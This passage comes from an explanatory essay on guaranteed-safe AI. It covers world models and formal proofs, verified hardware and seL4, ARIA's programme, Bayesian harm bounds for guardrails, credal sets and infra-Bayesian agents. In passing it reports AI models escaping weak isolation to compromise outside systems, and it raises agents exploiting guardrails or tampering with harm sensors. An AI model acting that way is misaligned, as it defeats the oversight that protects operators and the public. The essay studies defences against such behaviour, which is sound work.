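Omohundro replied that examples were lacking because proofs have been laborious, so people attempted them only when the stakes were high. He expected AI to make proofs much easier, and cited a forecast that AI would reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since passed that level. Easier proofs do not answer Dickson's objection, however, since Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs and thought that modelling and measurement would remain the bottleneck. Omohundro also replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they need not verify whatever systems they already have.

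Dalrymple and colleagues thought that known physics gives modellers a firm base. A critic objected that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure, so engineers rely on rough approximations and check them against measurements. Knowing the laws of physics therefore does not by itself give modellers a model that provably allows everything the world can do.

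Another commenter, who supports proofs about code, argued that a programmer can prove that a program behaves as specified, but that proving it never harms anything else is much harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might set off an undiscovered bug in a database server on the internet, so the proof would have to cover every such server. Omohundro had the narrower aim of securing infrastructure against AI attacks, which in this case would mean proving things about the server. A defender of Dalrymple and colleagues similarly accused Dickson of replacing narrow proposals, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, with impossible ones, such as simulating whole human bodies to see whether a piece of DNA is harmful.

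### What the word "guarantee" promises

Dickson understood the advocates to be promising failure rates of 0%. He would have found rough estimates much more reasonable, and noted that structural engineers call their own predictions estimates. Ammann replied that nobody promised zero risk. The formal definition supports her, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

But this only partly answers the complaint. A proved bound of one in a thousand is still a bound *in the model*, and the chance that the model is wrong comes on top of it. People who hear that a system is "guaranteed safe" will probably not realize that the guarantee depends on the model being right. De Millo and colleagues had the same worry about the word "VERIFIED". The term "conditional guarantee" would at least show that there is a condition.

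Hatfield-Dodds also objects to overclaiming, although he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. One reason for doubt he gives in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that existing verification tools can handle only systems of limited size, while even a small AI model has a few billion parameters. This limit is a serious problem for proofs about a network's internals but matters less for a gatekeeper, which checks only the outputs.

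His objection to world models is that they move the problem without solving it. Someone still has to convince him that the model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann would presumably answer that moving the problem into a document that experts can attack is progress. But threat modelling can also produce such a document, so the disagreement is about how much a proof adds once people have done the modelling. A proof adds most when there are too many possible combinations to check by hand, and little when the main worry is something nobody has listed.

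Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software could replace general AI. He expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, and says a simple loop can turn an AI tool that recommends actions into an agent that takes them. In his later comment on Ammann's reply, he calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He supports runtime monitoring, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That last objection does not hold for a conditional guarantee, because the proof covers only the cases in which the model holds, and a monitor can warn when the model stops holding.

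### What would change the sceptics' minds

Fetzer's point is a logical one and would hold even if every verified system worked perfectly. Evidence can count against the other sceptics' claims. De Millo and colleagues objected that nobody had verified a working system, such as one that prints real cheques. seL4 has since met that objection for software. The evidence that would count against Dickson's claim is still missing. It would be a proof of how a machine that people actually use behaves in the physical world.

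Hatfield-Dodds wants a demonstration project and says that further papers, however detailed, will not persuade him. He called the programme "vaporware", but added that he would love to see such a project and perhaps lose his bet. Another commenter thought the label was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that could serve as tests.

The choice of specification would matter greatly in any such test. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) needs only a few lines to refute the claim that verification is impossible, because he chooses a specification that is always true. Every program provably meets it, so the proof is worthless. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts are accordingly about "non-trivial safety properties", which he does not believe anyone will be able to specify and verify. To persuade him, a project would need to prove that a real system avoids some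 outcome that could plausibly have occurred. To persuade Smith as well, the project would then have to run the system in its real surroundings long enough to find out whether the model had left out something important.

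## The case for proving only what designers control

Dickson's doubts are mostly about things outside the machine, such as the surface of Mars or a human brain. Some advocates of formal guarantees accept much of this doubt, and so would limit proofs to components that people design and build, such as a chip, a lock or the core of an operating system. Engineers chose how such a component works, so they can describe it far better than they can describe a crowd. The world model used in the proof can also leave out nearly everything outside the component.

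### Hardware that checks proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, assume that some powerful AI systems will be hostile or will work for hostile people, so they put the safeguards into the equipment an AI would need to do harm. This *provably compliant hardware* contains a secure chip that checks each action against a formal rule before it happens. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the right key, and a graphics processor (the type of chip that runs most AI) that runs only programs that carry a proof of compliance with its rules.

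In this scheme, people write the specification with help from AI. An AI that nobody needs to trust then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small checker, which no AI may write, examines the proof, and the processor runs the program only if every step is valid. Even a hostile AI cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite the algorithms as ordinary code with proofs. One reader pointed out that somebody would first have to train and run the unproven network on hardware that is supposed to run only proven programs.

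Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to support their claim that no other path leads to controllable AI. The theorem implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find that way. This is right in principle for a computer with finitely many states, but it shows less about a physical system, because the axioms may allow things that the world does not. The 90-litre tank could not be proved safe when the model allowed 2 litres of rain a minute, but it would not overflow in 20 minutes if real rain stayed light.

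### A DNA synthesizer with an approved list

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA to order from a sequence of letters. Omohundro complained in 2024 that anyone could buy one for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what it makes, even though the smallpox sequence is public. The 2023 paper requires only that such machines have a proof of safety before they operate. In a later reply to Dickson, Omohundro proposed a rule much easier to check. The machine would make a sequence only if a governing body had signed it cryptographically, either because it was in a government database of safe sequences or because a committee overseeing new research had approved it.

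Call the approved list L, and let H be the set of sequences that could cause serious harm. For every sequence s, the engineers try to prove

$$\text{made}(s) \Rightarrow s \in L$$

which means that the machine makes only sequences on the list. This takes an analysis of the signature check and of the path from the check to the chemistry. The engineers need to know nothing about viruses. What the public wants, however, is

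$$\text{made}(s) \Rightarrow s \notin H$$

which follows only if L and H have no sequence in common. Whether they do depends on the people who write the list. If the committee approves a sequence that turns out to make a flu virus spread more easily, the machine will make it, and the engineers' proof will still be valid. A buyer could also order two harmless fragments and join them in another laboratory, unless the committee had thought of that.

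The biological question remains, but it is easier to handle cautiously because the committee can leave a sequence off the list when it isn't sure. A verifier that had to predict the effects of any sequence would need the model of the human body that Dickson thought impossible. However, a list also blocks useful research, which often needs new sequences. Commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), an essay that proposes projects for this approach, Hatfield-Dodds asked readers, as an exercise, to write a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Omohundro's answer would be the research committee, which has to judge each case.

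Even the engineers' part needs a world model, though a small one. It assumes that nobody can forge a signature or steal the signing key, that the chemistry produces the sequence the chip ordered, and that nobody can open the case and connect the chemistry to another computer. To protect the last assumption, Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. They list proving that such sensors work as an open problem.

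A mechanical lock would be a simpler test of whether people can prove things about physical objects under attack. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest designing one with a proof that nobody can pick it. A commenter asked whether an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable teeth would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, and that for the most critical infrastructure the class should include anything that obeys the laws of physics. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes the aim of provably safe AI as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". Even though designers control the lock, they still have to model what an attacker can do.

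Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would verify such a design and build three copies of it by the end of 2026. A *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* co-author took the bet, but later put the chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started. The lack of projects suggests that few people have tried, but it is little evidence of whether the task is possible.

Computer chips have the same problem on a smaller scale. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows, which would be impossible if memory stored only what programs write to it. Omohundro thinks a full defence will probably need a model of the chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour.

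### What seL4 and HACMS achieved

The approach has had its best results in software. An operating system's kernel controls the memory and processor time that all other programs use. The developers of seL4, one such kernel, wrote a formal specification of how it should respond to each request, then used a proof assistant to prove that its C code does only what the specification allows. This rules out many common faults, including the memory errors that attackers often exploit. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, one program cannot read or alter another's data without permission.

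The developers publish the assumptions behind these proofs. The hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly code must work correctly, and devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy or restricted. The proofs leave out timing channels, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take. An attacker who cannot exploit the kernel's code can still try to exploit any of these.

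DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested whether software with such proofs could withstand real attackers in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Its engineers used seL4 and other verified components to rebuild the software of vehicles including a small drone and a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA then hired a *red team*, a group of experts who try to break in. In one exercise, the red team started with full control of one compartment of the helicopter's mission computer and tried to reach the critical systems. It could crash that compartment but could not get out of it. Ammann reports that the verified components held up under sustained attack, including on a helicopter with people on board.

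The red team tested whether the proofs' assumptions held well enough on a real aircraft, which the proofs themselves could not establish. A failed attack is limited evidence, since a better-funded team with more time might have succeeded. The proofs showed only that an intruder in one compartment could not take over another, whatever the weather or the pilot. HACMS did not try to prove that the helicopter would fly safely, so it avoided the modelling problem that Dickson raised about the Mars lander.

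Even this much took a lot of work. According to Ammann's call for proposals, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines.

### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a much broader aim. ARIA wanted to build a gatekeeper from scientific world models and mathematical proofs, with quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It invited teams to use the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning side.

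In November 2025, the programme cancelled that machine-learning strand. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was then its director. In an interview with ARIA, he said that AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. The £18 million went to the programme's tools for modelling and proof.

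The programme then cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, although existing projects could finish. Its original purpose was to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. Ammann's programme said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Demonstrating a safer alternative presumably matters less once the riskier systems are already in use.

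The thesis Ammann published in May 2026 starts with cybersecurity. Her reasons are that AI is making attacks cheaper and that HACMS had shown that verified software can resist them. Dalrymple had also argued that feedback comes much faster in information technology, so the programme could have an effect sooner.

None of these reasons is that world models had failed. Dalrymple said his conviction in the original vision was unchanged, and Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The tools should handle both ordinary probabilities and *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can justify a single probability. At most, the change suggests that the programme's leaders expect useful guarantees about software sooner than about power grids.

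The May 2026 call for proposals gives a good argument for small world models. It concentrates on "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending bits through wires. One suggested target is the server program that administrators use to log in to remote machines, and the attacker may send it any bytes. The designers don't have to predict what an attacker will try, because the proof covers every possible message. This is nondeterminism again, but the possibilities are much easier to list completely than everything that could happen in rush-hour traffic.

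Pure cyber excludes attacks that trick people, exploit incorrect settings, compromise suppliers or measure physical side effects of the hardware. The call warns that a specification may be incomplete, that real attackers may use routes the designers left out, and that trusted components may fail. Each project therefore works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the result and choose the next target. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs.

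AI has already made some of this work much easier. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI in 2026 to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Proving this requires almost no world model, but the guarantee is modest, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

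ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. By late November 2026, the programme had announced no results from them.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the narrow approach to the software through which AI agents act. Its proof assumes nothing about how the AI behaves, but it does assume that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the modelled interface.

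### Whether narrow guarantees add up

Many of the harms people fear from AI don't require it to break any component. A chatbot can manipulate its users through the ordinary text its operators want it to send. One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay accepted that engineers might prove that a voting system runs as designed, but objected that this would not prevent AI-created bioweapons. The commenter concluded that such a modest programme could not be an alternative to pausing AI development.

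Omohundro replied that the low ambition applied only to the first stage. For example, people cannot fully trust a hardware-enforced agreement until they have hardware that nobody can break. The essay describes a growing "formally safe zone" that would make it harder for AI systems to take over. This idea is close to Ammann's argument about water supplies and power grids.

Whether narrow guarantees add up in this way depends on the structure of the attack. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss terrorists who use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. If the terrorists need all of these steps, a reliable barrier at any one of them is enough, and further barriers are backups in case it fails. But each step may have substitutes. If nine out of ten manufacturers fit their synthesizers with an approved list, the terrorists can buy from the tenth. Guarantees are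 worth much less against an attacker who has several routes, unless they cover nearly all of those routes.

This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards that all sufficiently powerful hardware must meet. Their proposal therefore depends on a political assumption as well as technical ones, and Ammann's programme has already lost confidence that international agreement on gatekeepers will come in time. Competition makes agreement harder. Another commenter predicted that demanding proofs for every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Omohundro held that an AI should not act in a dangerous setting unless it can prove its actions safe, but a company whose rivals skip the proofs may disagree.

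Cybersecurity has the same problem of alternative routes. According to Ammann's call, pure cyber attacks account for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, which comes to trillions of pounds a year. Eliminating them would be very valuable, but the other 60–70% would remain, and attackers would probably shift to those methods. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that met this specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password.

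However, some feared harms do pass through components that people build. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists respond to incidents in which AI models got past inadequate isolation and compromised outside organisations' systems. Stronger containment would directly address such incidents, and verified software could provide part of it. The signatories also ask for alignment research, because an AI connected to the internet must be allowed to do some things there, and people are still poor at predicting which of those things will cause harm. For the most dangerous cases, they recommend that developers by default disconnect from the internet any AI models capable of cyberattacks, a barrier that requires no proof about software.

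## The case for models that state their own uncertainty

Suppose the owner of the water tank adds an emergency pump that drains it when the level gets too high, and wants a guarantee that the pump fails on no more than 2% of starts. Any proof needs a failure rate, which designers can't simply choose the way they choose how a lock works. Somebody has to estimate it from limited evidence.

Some researchers want to compute guarantees over many possible worlds instead of one. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. The Bayesian approach gives each theory of the world a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Other researchers prefer to compute the worst case over a set of probability distributions, without judging which of them is likely.

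### Averaging over theories, or taking the cautious one

Suppose there are only two theories about the pump: it fails on 1% of starts, or it fails on 5%. The owner begins by giving each a probability of one half, called the *prior*. The pump then starts 50 times without failing. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of 50 clean starts under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of the 5% theory, its *posterior*, is

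$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^{50}}{0.5 \times 0.95^{50} + 0.5 \times 0.99^{50}} \approx 0.113$$

Weighting the two failure rates by their posterior probabilities gives 0.887 × 1% + 0.113 × 5%, or about 1.5%. The pump passes on that estimate, although there is an 11% chance that its true failure rate is 5%, far more than the owner allows.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test for a *guardrail*, a system that blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go against that member, so the test uses the committee's highest estimate of harm, which can never be lower than the right member's. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the guardrail also needs a rule for deciding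 which ones to ignore.

### Deriving the harm bound

The theories are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and i* is the true one. P(i) is the prior of theory i, and P(i | D) is its posterior after data D. Unlike the usual statistics of testing, the derivation does not require i.i.d. data (independent draws from one fixed distribution). This matters because an AI that changes its behaviour as it learns also changes the data it sees.

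**Step 1.** Let W be 1/P(i* | D), which is large when the true theory looks implausible. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{\text{new}} = W \times \frac{\sum_j P(j \mid D)\, P_j(z \mid D)}{P_{i^*}(z \mid D)}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the probability of z averaged over all theories, and the denominator is its probability under the true theory. The true theory generates the data, so z occurs with the probability in the denominator, and the two cancel when one computes the expected value of the new W. This leaves W times a sum of averaged probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so W never rises on average.

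**Step 2.** A positive quantity that never rises on average is unlikely ever to become very large. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a 5% chance of multiplying by twenty at some point, people could buy, wait for that point and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality makes this exact. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. W starts at 1/P(i*), so with probability at least 1 − δ,

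$$P(i^* \mid D) \geq \delta\, P(i^*) \quad \text{at all times}$$

**Step 3.** Choose a number α smaller than δP(i*). Rank the theories by posterior, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is kept. By step 2, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is at least α at all times, so the true theory is always kept.

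**Step 4.** Call the kept theories K, let H be the harm, and let x be the proposed action and its context. The largest estimate in K cannot be smaller than the true theory's estimate:

$$P(H \mid x, D, i^*) \leq \max_{i \in K} P(H \mid x, D, i)$$

The guardrail computes the right-hand side and blocks the action if the result is above the limit.

Each theory about the pump has a prior of one half. An owner who wants 95% confidence needs α below 0.025, and might choose 0.02. After 50 clean starts, the 5% theory has a posterior of 0.113 and is still included, so the bound is 5% and the pump does not pass. After 100 clean starts, that posterior has fallen to 0.016, so the theory is excluded, the bound becomes 1% and the pump passes. An owner who wants 99% confidence needs α below 0.005 and would have to keep testing.

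Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for i.i.d. data. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its estimate of harm and relies on the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. But the result holds only after enough data, and it does not specify how much is enough. After 50 clean starts, the products are 0.0089 for the 1% theory and 0.0056 for the 5% theory, so the guardrail would already rely on the 1% theory and pass the pump. A pump that fails on 5% of starts has a 7.7% chance of starting cleanly 50 times in a row.

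### What the bound assumes

The main assumption is *realizability*, which means that the true description of the world is among the theories considered. Here it must also have a positive prior. The other assumptions are that:

- someone can choose α below δP(i*), even though nobody knows which theory is true or, therefore, what its prior is;
- the theories form a list, possibly an infinite one;
- each theory gives a definite probability of harm;
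- the guardrail can compute the posteriors and find the most cautious theory in K.

The pump shows what can happen without realizability. Suppose it fails on 2.3% of starts, a rate that matches neither theory. Each failure multiplies the odds of the 5% theory by 5, and each clean start multiplies them by about 0.96. These effects balance when 2.5% of starts fail. At 2.3%, failures are too rare to offset the clean starts, so in the long run the posterior settles on the 1% theory. The guardrail then passes a pump that breaks the 2% limit, and more data increase the probability it assigns to the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues give a case in which the posterior never settles. The coin is fair, but the only theories are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior then swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

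Realizability also doesn't solve the problem of faulty records. If a sensor records harm, the theories "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" fit the data equally well while the sensor works, so no amount of such data will favour the first. However, a small enough α will probably keep both theories in K, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

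Computation is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the posteriors, but say that approximating K is much harder. They list two open problems, correcting for the networks' errors and stopping an agent from learning to exploit them.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Their bandit had ten arms, each with ten features that were randomly present or absent. A hidden list specified which features counted toward the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Each reward also included random noise with a variance of 1. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists all had the same prior probability.

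If any single reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. Episodes lasted up to 25 rounds, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, there were many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per round, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

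With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proof gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee once α is above 0.001. The middle settings, which balanced safety and reward, therefore probably had no guarantee. In a separate test without blocking, the bound overestimated the risk more often than the theory required. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The bound did well overall because of less dangerous actions, where mistakes matter less. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the experiment did not test realizability.

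### Scientist AI

Bengio has since proposed *Scientist AI*, a system whose main job would be to estimate such posteriors (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, the organisation developing it, expects it to help with scientific research and act as a guardrail on AI agents.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest safety argument for models that state their own uncertainty. It describes a Predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. For example, a page by the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society made a statement, and the Predictor has to infer whether the statement is true. This should discourage it from imitating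 the goals of the people who wrote its data. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) It uses the Predictor's posterior estimate, which averages over theories, rather than the estimate from the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. For the pump after 50 clean starts, the average is 1.5% and the highest plausible estimate is 5%. An average is easier to compute and will block fewer harmless answers, but a minority of theories that predict disaster has much less influence on it. A low threshold can make up for part of this.

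The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor that systematically understates harm. It has the form

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would need coordinated errors across many questions, and that C is small because training does not directly favour such errors. The arguments are plausible, but the paper does not measure either number.

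The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what would happen. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even an entirely honest Predictor can miss it. The paper says its theorems do not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

The paper explicitly requires realizability, meaning that at least one correct causal model is in the class considered. Bengio and colleagues support this assumption by allowing models to be programs of any length, which could express every known scientific theory. That makes it more plausible that a correct model has *some* prior weight, but the weight could be tiny, because their prior strongly favours short programs. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write starts with a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Applying the 2024 bound to that theory would require an even smaller α,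 and the guardrail would have to account for almost any theory that the evidence did not overwhelmingly contradict.

None of this has been fully tested, since the system is still under development. According to LawZero (2026), computing resources donated by NVIDIA will help train and evaluate the system's core components.

### Sets of probabilities

The pump's owner may have no good reason to give each theory a prior of one half. Perhaps the manufacturer can say only that the failure rate is between 1% and 5%. A *credal set* can represent this range without a prior. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines a credal set in the standard way, as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, here the rates of exactly 1% and 5%, and "convex" means it includes every weighted average of its members.

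For a credal set K and a payoff f, the worst-case expectation is

$$\underline{E}_K[f] = \min_{P \in K} E_P[f]$$

Let f be 1 if the pump starts and 0 if it fails. The worst-case expectation of f is then 0.95, so the best available guarantee is a failure rate of at most 5%. Nobody can certify the 2% limit, because the set includes rates up to 5%. An engineer who had to choose a single estimate might have picked 1.5%, which passes, or the midpoint, 3%, which doesn't, so the result would have depended on a choice that the evidence didn't justify. The set doesn't show that the pump breaks the limit either, since the rate could be 1%. The owner needs more evidence or a better design.

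A second pump might help. If the two pumps fail independently, both fail on at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of starts, well within the limit. But if they share a power supply, one fault could stop both. Without evidence of independence, the credal set has to include distributions in which the pumps always fail together, and the bound goes back to 5%.

The Bayesian bound in step 4 is also a worst case over a set of theories, but the posterior determines which theories are in the set, so the set depends on the prior as well as the data.

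### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for agents that cannot fully describe their world. Such an agent is part of that world and may share it with people and machines at least as complicated as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the problem with two players, Alice and Bob. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may fall outside it. If Bob adopts a strategy that does, Alice's assumption about him is false.

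An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, as the tank model does with its range for rainfall. An agent's hypothesis can therefore be true without being complete.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the mathematics and present the first working implementation for simple decision problems. Each member of a hypothesis is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a constant. It assigns a plan with payoff f the value

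$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b$$

The agent finds each plan's lowest value across all members and chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest. Where it has good grounds for probabilities, it can still average in the ordinary way. When it has only one distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

The constant b keeps the agent's plans consistent as it learns. Suppose worn seals cause exactly a third of pump breakdowns, while power faults and blockages cause the rest in unknown proportions. A technician can bring kit A, which fixes seals and blockages, or kit B, which fixes power faults and blockages. Kit A might fix only a third of breakdowns, because there may be no blockages. Kit B fixes two thirds whatever the proportions, so the technician plans to bring kit B.

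The owner then reports that nothing is blocking the pump. If the technician updates each distribution separately, kit B's worst-case chance of success is now zero, because there may be no power faults, while kit A's is still one third. The technician would switch to kit A, even though a policy of switching lowers the guaranteed success rate over all breakdowns from two thirds to one third.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this. Let L equal 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The update is

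$$(\lambda\mu,\ b) \;\to\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\ b + \lambda E_\mu[(1 - L) f]\big)$$

followed by a rescaling. In effect, b now stores what the plan would have achieved in the cases that the observation ruled out. Either kit would have fixed a blockage, so b is the probability of a blockage. Kit B still scores two thirds under every distribution and kit A as little as one third, so the technician sticks to the plan.

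Learning is possible with such hypotheses, but computation may limit it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proposed a setting in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action. An adversary picks the true hypothesis at the start and, in each round, picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows. The learner tries to match the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also showed that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

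Kosoy and Pathak still assume that one of the hypotheses is true. A partial hypothesis makes fewer claims, so it has fewer ways to be false, but it can be false. If frost raises the pump's failure rate to 7%, a set of rates that stops at 5% is wrong, and so is the guarantee based on it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues also suggested looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, so the two approaches may become more similar.

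### The price of a wider set

As with the tank's rainfall, a wider set makes the guarantee safer but harder to use. An owner who worries about frost could let the pump's failure rate be anything from 1% to 10%, but could then promise only a 10% limit. A set from 0% to 100% would certainly contain the true rate but guarantee nothing. A smaller α has a similar effect on the Bayesian bound, as in the exploding bandit example.

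Aryal and colleagues measured this drawback in an experiment with two arms, one giving a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability of being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not. *Regret* is how far an agent falls short of the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the world.

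| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky worlds, caution gave no benefit when the prior was correct but prevented many catastrophes when the prior was badly wrong. In the mostly safe worlds, it prevented the few remaining catastrophes but made the median regret about a hundred times higher. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe is and how much we trust the prior.

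Designers can reduce the loss from worst-case reasoning by using it only where they have no basis for a probability. The infra-Bayesian agent in this experiment used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave the higher reward, and the worst case only for whether the world was risky. Its designers had to decide which method to use for each question, and they had to know that risky worlds were possible.

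## Can any safety strategy avoid assumptions about the world?

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided catastrophes only because its designers had specified that risky worlds were possible. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that every strategy for making AI safe depends on some assumption of this kind. A small example is enough to prove this claim for strategies meant to guarantee a good *outcome*.

### Two buttons

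An agent must press one of two buttons, once. In world A the left button kills it, and in world B the right one does. Everything the agent can observe before pressing is the same in both worlds.

Let p be the probability that the agent presses left. It may arrive at p by careful reasoning or by tossing a coin, but it has the same information in both worlds, so p is the same in both. The agent dies with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so they cannot both be below one half:

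$$\max(p,\ 1-p) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Greater intelligence doesn't help. An agent that is 99% sure it is in world A will probably press right, which kills it if it is actually in world B. Tossing a coin gives the best worst-case chance of survival, which is one half. Adding more buttons can lower that chance. Suppose there are ten buttons and ten possible worlds, and each world has a different button as its only safe one. The agent's chances of survival in the ten worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it survives with probability at most one tenth.

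If the first agent also has a third button that it knows is safe, it can press that one and survive in both worlds. But it can know this only if somebody has ruled out a world C in which the third button is fatal. If C is still possible, the agent's probabilities of death in the three worlds again add up to 1, so in at least one of them it dies with probability at least one third.

In practice, the third button is usually "do nothing" or "switch off". That is reasonable for a chatbot but not for an autopilot in flight. The owner of the water tank might treat a shut valve as safe, but 3 litres of rain a minute would still overflow the tank.

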